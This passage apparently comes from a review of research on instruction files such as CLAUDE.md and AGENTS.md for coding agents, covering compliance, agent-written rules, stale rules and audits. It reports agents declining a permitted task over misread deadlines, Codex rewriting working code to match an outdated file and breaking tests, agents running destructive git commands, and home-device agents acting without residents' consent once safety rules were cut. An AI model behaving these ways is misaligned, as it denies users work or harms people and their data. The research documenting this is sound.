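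The type of task mattered much more. Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule in 84.4% of functions when it built a button component, but in only 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Its odds of following the rule also fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function in a session. At that rate, an agent that started at 75% compliance would drop to about 63% after ten more functions. The decline varied widely between tasks, and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis, so it needs an independent test.

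Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) found in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* that models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. They asked 20 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write a business report containing specified keywords. With 500 keywords, the best model included only about 68% of them.

The two results are compatible because the studies increased different things. McMillan added text around one rule and measured only that rule. Jaroslawicz and colleagues added requirements that a single answer had to meet. Real instruction files fall between these cases. The median file in Chakrabarti's data had 39 instructions, far fewer than the 500 in the Jaroslawicz study, and many of them apply only to certain tasks. McMillan's models are also newer, and an agent can check and revise its code over many steps.

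Some claims about long instructions measure whether a model follows all of them, which becomes harder even if no single rule gets harder to follow. If a model follows each of *n* rules with the same probability *p*, and the rules don't affect one another, the chance that it follows them all is:

```
P(all n rules followed) = pⁿ
```

If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all of them 54% of the time when there are 12 rules and 14% of the time when there are 39. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark with about 12 requirements per set of instructions, concludes that models rarely follow overly long instructions perfectly. That could be true even if length had no effect on how often models follow each rule.

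Some rules are also hard to follow even when given alone. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave GPT-4o one coding rule at a time. The model followed an indentation rule every time, a line-length limit 86.8% of the time and a rule on variable-name length 79.4% of the time. Shortening the file would not solve that problem, but an automatic check could. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that ContextCov, a system that turns AGENTS.md rules into such checks, reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% for the same rules in the prompt alone.

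Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of rules from 0 to 50 and found that Opus 4.6 solved between 59% and 67% of tasks, with no clear trend. They measured whether the model solved the tasks, not whether it followed the rules, so it may have ignored many of them without failing a test.

There is no good evidence that shortening a file from 500 lines to 200 would make Sonnet 4.6 follow a simple rule more often. Lower cost and easier maintenance are stronger reasons for a shorter file. McMillan's result may not apply to harder rules or newer models. Opus 4.7 followed the rule in 82.0% of functions when it produced code, but it ran on a different version of Claude Code. None of the experiments on length included Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5.

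### Testing rules written after a correction

Unlike the experiments above, two studies with very different designs test what happens when an agent records a correction for later sessions.

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* reports on a team at Microsoft whose agents followed rules taken from review comments and other sources. The study tracked nine kinds of mistake after the team added a rule against each, and counted no recurrences in 74 "session exposures".

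This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The 74 exposures count every recorded session after each rule was added, but only four of the 11 sessions consisted mainly of writing code. In the others, such as reviews and incident investigations, the agent may have had no chance to repeat the mistake. The study has no comparison without the rules. It doesn't name the models or report how often the mistakes occurred before the rules were added.

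Cortex (Giampieri, 2026), a tool for Claude Code, runs a controlled test of each rule or skill the agent writes. It logs the developer's corrections and saves fixes from past sessions as tasks it can run again. When a correction has come up at least three times, or several saved tasks fail for the same reason, the agent writes one new rule or skill. Cortex then runs the saved tasks with and without the addition, and keeps the addition only if it improves the results without making any task noticeably worse.

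The test used a small artificial repository with four conventions that Haiku 4.5 often broke. One required code to read the current time only through the project's own clock module. A script took the developer's role, and Haiku 4.5 wrote the rules. Giampieri repeated the process four times, then tried the resulting rules and skills on 30 new tasks.

On tasks that involved the conventions, the rules raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by 55.0 points (95% interval 34.1 to 74.1). On ordinary bugs, the rate fell by 0.8 points. The results differ from Gloaguen and colleagues' because the convention tasks tested the conventions directly and the rules covered what the model had been getting wrong.

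The size of the effect depends on the conditions of the experiment. Giampieri chose conventions that the model broke, and Cortex discarded rules that failed its test. A developer who types "add this to CLAUDE.md" does not filter rules this way. The rules and skills from one of the four runs added 66.7 points for Haiku 4.5 but only 5.6 for Sonnet 5, because the stronger model already followed most of the conventions. On a real open-source project, the agent needed few corrections and Cortex wrote nothing.

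How the text loaded also mattered. Of the 18 items that Cortex kept, 16 were path-specific rules, which load whether or not the agent chooses them. In 198 attempts where a skill was available throughout the session, Haiku 4.5 never opened it. A lesson stored as a skill may have no effect, even if the agent writes it well.

In one run, Giampieri also compared the agent's rules with the project's contribution guide, which states the same four conventions. None of the other studies comes as close to comparing an agent's version of a rule with the project's existing one. Haiku 4.5 scored 11.1 points higher with its own rules than with the guide added to CLAUDE.md, though the 95% interval starts at zero. However, the agent's rules loaded only alongside the files they covered, while the guide was always in context, so the difference may come from when the text loaded rather than who wrote it.

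## Do rules outlast the mistakes and models they were written for?

Some rules stay in the file after they become obsolete, which can happen in two ways. A newer model may no longer make the mistake that a rule prevents, or the repository may change until the rule no longer fits. In the tide-table project, a better model might use UTC without the instruction. If the team replaces `make` with another build tool, the line about `make check` becomes wrong for every model. The evidence on newer models is mainly one small case study and Anthropic's account of cutting its own instructions. There is more evidence on changing repositories, including an experiment in which agents followed outdated rules about nine times in ten.

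### Six weeks of failures in one repository

The case study covers a private repository that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi runs with three agent tools, under a policy that agents must ask before they edit a rule. The repository received 912 commits from 4 September to 15 October 2026. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi searched the commits, logs and a diary for agent failures and found 118, three of them from outside those six weeks. The fix was a written rule in 23 cases, and the rest needed a change to code or a correction to a document.

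Two Claude models classified the failures separately, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi settled their disagreements. The models agreed well on the type of fix (kappa of 0.89) and less well on the kind of failure (0.65). The largest group was stale documentation (48 failures), followed by wrong facts an agent stated (20). Only four failures were rule violations.

In 39 cases, the same kind of failure happened again after the fix. In eight cases, it did not happen again for at least a week, and in the other 71 it was too early to tell or the records were unclear. A fix often covered one narrow case, so these figures don't show that most fixes failed. For example, a check on the number of skills in the documentation could not catch a reference to a renamed script.

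Meanwhile, AGENTS.md grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then added an automated check that limits its size, and by 15 October it was down to 1,435 words. But rules had moved into skills and files for single directories. The total rule text rose from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days, fell to 11,877 after a manual clean-up, and was back up to 15,122 by the end. AGENTS.md got shorter over the last four weeks, so its length alone was a poor guide to how much rule text there was.

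### Replaying old failures without the fix

To test whether the fixes were still necessary, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi chose five past failures and made two copies of the repository for each. One copy had the files as they stood just before the fix, and the other added the fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
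|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old skill counts in the documentation after adding a skill | Automated check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a newer log entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using an em dash in a cover letter | Automated check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Running `git reset --hard` and losing unsaved notes | Hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Estimating at least twice the actual run time | Written rule | Agent declined | Agent declined |

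Only the stale counts recurred. With the check in place, git rejected the agent's first commit and printed the incorrect lines, which the agent then corrected. The missing runs are those in which the agent declined the task. The repository has a skill for postponing inessential work when a deadline is close, and the agent read the date from the computer's clock, which made the deadlines in the old copies look imminent.

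Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that lessons can outlive the failures behind them, because three of the four completed tasks went well without the fix. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, since only the replay about the reversed decision removed a written rule and put the agent in the situation the rule was for. In the cover-letter replay, a written ban on em dashes stayed in both copies, so the replay tested only the automated check. In the `git reset` replay, the agent saved the notes another way and never tried the dangerous command, so the hook had nothing to block.

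Three runs also say little about a mistake that an agent makes only sometimes. If the agent makes it in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is:

```
P(no failure in n runs) = (1 − p)ⁿ
```

An agent that still quoted the reversed decision in one run out of five would pass three runs in a row 51% of the time. With 95% confidence, three passes rule out only failure rates above about 63%. Even the result for the stale counts could be chance (p = 0.10), though the way the check stopped the error makes that unlikely.

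A failure may disappear for reasons other than a newer model. The original incidents happened with Claude Opus models and in Antigravity, another agent tool, and the reconstructed request may lack whatever triggered them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi therefore repeated two of the replays on other models. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 used an em dash in two of 12 cover letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used none in 12. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be due to chance. The agent tried to commit one of the two letters with an em dash while the check was active, and the check rejected it.

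In the other replay, on time estimates, Sonnet 4.5 gave an estimate at least twice too long in two of three runs without the written rule and in two of three runs with it. As far as three runs can show, the rule was ineffective on this model rather than obsolete.

### Which rules a better model can make unnecessary

The clearest account from a laboratory is Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). In July, the company said it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. The old prompt told Claude to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. The new one tells it to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code. Anthropic says the strict rule was worth having, though it was sometimes wrong, because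 older models often wrote incorrect comments.

Anthropic gives no figures for the evaluations, and it moved some of the text, such as the instructions on code review and verification, into skills rather than deleting it. The system prompt also differs from a project's CLAUDE.md because it contains general advice for every project, which a model can learn from training. Anthropic advises users to devote most of CLAUDE.md to the pitfalls of their own codebase, which a model is much less likely to have learned.

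In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a developer of coding agents says that mechanisms built around a model's earlier weaknesses can become redundant, while others, such as fast verification, stay useful.

Rules about a project's own commands and paths seem to last longer. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote requests that called for rules maintainers had added to skills. Including the new rule in the skill raised the share of answers that complied by an average of 41 percentage points across 16 open models. In 12 comparisons between older and newer models of the same family, the gain did not differ significantly, and a difference of more than about eight points is unlikely. One rule told the agent to read `knowledge/projects/_index.md` before filing a note, and even a more capable model could not guess that path.

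In Giampieri's test of Cortex, the same rules helped Haiku 4.5 far more than Sonnet 5, which seems to contradict this, but Sonnet 5 was working inside the repository and could find the conventions itself. In the main test by Wang and colleagues, the models answered once and could not look at the files. When four agents could explore the repository, the gain fell to between 16 and 36 points. A newer model may therefore make a project rule unnecessary if the code shows the convention clearly, but probably not if the information appears only in the rule.

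Maintainers seldom record which model they wrote a rule for. Wang and colleagues found a model version in the subject line of only 0.4% of commits that revised a skill. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends storing the model version and a retest date with each rule.

### When the repository changes

Drift, where documentation no longer matches the repository it describes, accounts for 48 of the 118 failures Hassanzadeh Aliabadi reports, or 41%. However, 35 of those 48 come from two full audits on a single day. Without that day, drift accounts for 13 of 83 failures, or 16%, so its share depends heavily on how thoroughly someone checks for it.

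Most references to files and folders stay correct, at least for a while. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* tracked, for a median of 1.7 months, 44,732 references that were valid when written, and found that only 2.6% went stale. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the stale ones, mostly in the same commit that moved or deleted the file. The unfixed ones had been stale for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

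Even well-maintained projects miss some outdated instructions. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a skill in the repository of Supabase, a database platform. For 13 days after the dashboard moved to version 19 of React, a library for building interfaces, the skill still listed version 18. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's Codex repository included an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

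Xu and Wu also measured what agents do with an outdated rule. They built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently followed one convention and the instruction file required another, such as `print` instead of `logging`. Across the projects, each convention was sometimes the one in the code and sometimes the one in the instruction file, so a model's own preference could not explain the results. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

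The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the two in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. The main exceptions were rules about money and configuration, where it followed the file less than half the time. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

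The result reversed when one sentence in the user's own instruction file told the agent to follow the existing code wherever code and documentation disagree, and to report each inconsistency. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices, and all the tests passed. Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how the text reaches the model. The software delivers the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output, and developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a file can't redirect them. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since an explicit instruction about this conflict would probably work whatever the cause.

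The instruction to follow existing code could do harm where the file is right and the code is outdated. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may import which others. Existing code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written, while only four were followed at first and broken later. One project banned imports of a component library called MUI, saying "we are actively removing it". It had 132 such imports when the rule appeared and 74 at the end of the study. The rule was serving its purpose, and an agent told to follow the existing code might have added more MUI imports. Xu and Wu did not test this case, because in all their projects the file was outdated rather than the code.

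Anthropic advises users on its support page to leave out aspirational rules that the team doesn't follow. But if a migration is under way, it is probably better to keep the rule and state how far it applies, for example "new code must not import MUI; older files still do". This also shows an agent which of the two patterns to copy.

### How much drift an audit finds

Every month, an agent checks the documentation in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository for statements that are no longer true. To test this audit, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi copied the repository as it stood just before three commits that corrected 47 stale statements, and planted 20 more errors in the copy. Three models then each ran the audit three times.

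| Model | Known stale statements found (of 47) | Planted errors found (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 26.2% | 65.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 41.1% | 83.3% |

In every run, at least 93% of what the agent reported was correct, so a person can trust most of the findings but can't assume they are complete. Running the audit again helps somewhat. The three Sonnet runs together found 30 of the 47 statements, but all nine runs missed the same 12. Opus handed its file reading to smaller Haiku models, which may be why it found fewer than Sonnet.

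The agents were best at finding errors that another file contradicts. Across the nine runs, they found 30 of the 37 stale statements of this kind, but only two of the five that only the git history could reveal. Among the planted errors, they always noticed a wrong schedule but noticed a wrong description of what a script does only a third of the time. Real drift was harder to find than planted errors, so a test with only planted errors would have made the audit look much more effective.

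The 50% figure may be too high, because an earlier audit by a language model had found 22 of the 47 statements, which biases the list towards errors that such audits can detect. The agents also found nine real errors that were not on the list, so there was more drift than the list recorded.

### When two instruction files disagree

A project that keeps both a CLAUDE.md and an AGENTS.md can update one and forget the other. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic, each pair from two formats in one repository. In 62 pairs (16.1%), an agent would act differently depending on which section it followed, for instance by running `npm install` instead of `pnpm install`. The researchers found no pair in which an agent could not follow both sections.

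Some of these differences may be intentional. Half of the 386 pairs covered different directories or components, and a website and its server can reasonably use different package managers. Other differences look like mistakes. In Dawarich, a location-history app, AGENTS.md specifies Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, while CLAUDE.md requires Biome. Claude Code ignores AGENTS.md by default when a CLAUDE.md is present, so Claude and Codex could format the same file differently.

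Inconsistent headings make such differences easy to overlook. In repositories with both files, the topics overlapped almost completely (0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the wording of the headings overlapped by only 0.27. A developer who edits the "Running tests" section in one file may not notice the "Test commands" section in the other.

Keeping one file and pointing the other to it removes the problem. Six of the pull requests that dos Santos and colleagues examined merged a project's agent documentation into a single file. In Zarzycki's census, most projects with both files already point one to the other.

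### Ways to retire a rule

Anthropic says Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command flags wording meant for earlier models, mentions of missing files or commands, and contradictions between files. It checks CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md, rules, skills and the user's personal files, and requires version 2.1.283 or later. Anthropic doesn't report how many outdated rules it finds. Claude can easily check whether a file exists, but if nobody recorded which model a rule was written for, it has to guess from the wording whether the rule is still necessary.

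To test whether a rule is still needed, a developer can restore the situation that led to the mistake, remove the rule and run the task again. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, but rare mistakes take more runs to detect. A developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs in 5% of runs, and 299 for one that occurs in 1%. At 12 cents a run, 59 runs cost about $7. At the $1.30 a run that Gloaguen and colleagues measured for Sonnet 4.5 on real programming tasks, testing a single rule 59 times costs $77. When rules overlap, one can also prevent the mistake that another was written for, as may have happened with the ban on em dashes, so after deleting several rules it is worth replaying the tasks with all of them removed.

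If a rule is still necessary and a program can check it, a hook or automated check can replace the written rule, but checks need maintenance too. In 74 sessions, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's hook blocked 13 of 19 commands that delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite the shared git history. But it blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command, and it missed `git reset --hard` when the agent put another option before `reset`. After each new check on the documentation, a different kind of drift appeared within nine days.

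For rules that go stale because the code changes, a warning at the right time may work better than a regular review. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a one-developer project in which outdated documents led agents to write conflicting code at least twice. In one case, an agent connected a game's damage calculations to code the developer had already replaced. A hook now checks recent commits against a list of which document covers which files, and warns the agent at the start of the session if the files have changed but the document hasn't. Anthropic's support page suggests a quarterly read-through to delete anything stale, but most of the stale paths in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* went wrong within a month of being written.

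### Reasons to keep an old rule

Some rules cover situations that a replay is unlikely to include, and a team that judges these rules by task success may delete them. In *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) tested this approach on 12 skills for controlling devices such as cameras in a simulated home. They deleted each instruction unless the agent completed noticeably fewer permitted tasks without it. This removed at least 94% of the instructions for each of four models and left 31 of the 48 shortened skills empty.

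The deleted text included rules about consent. In every test task the residents had already agreed, so deleting those rules changed nothing the test could measure. The researchers then made the same requests without permission. With the full skills, GPT-5.6 Sol never carried out a forbidden action in 108 attempts, but with the shortened skills it did so 43 times. Grok 4.6's count rose from 0 to 58. When the software checked permission before each action, no model carried out a forbidden action, although GPT-5.6 Sol then completed too few of the permitted tasks to pass the test.

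Home devices differ from code repositories, but a rule like "Do not edit anything under `generated/`" has the same weakness. If none of the replayed tasks gives the agent a reason to edit that folder, the rule will look unnecessary, so a team should test such a rule with a task that does. Where a mistake would do serious harm, it makes sense to keep the rule or replace it with a permission setting, even after many runs without a mistake.

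A team may also go back to a weaker model, and a rule that Sonnet 5.5 no longer needs could then matter again. One developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* describes switching to a smaller model for a particular task, then switching again a few days later when an updated model outperformed it. Such a rule can matter even within one session, since Opus 5.5 passed work to Haiku during the audit test.
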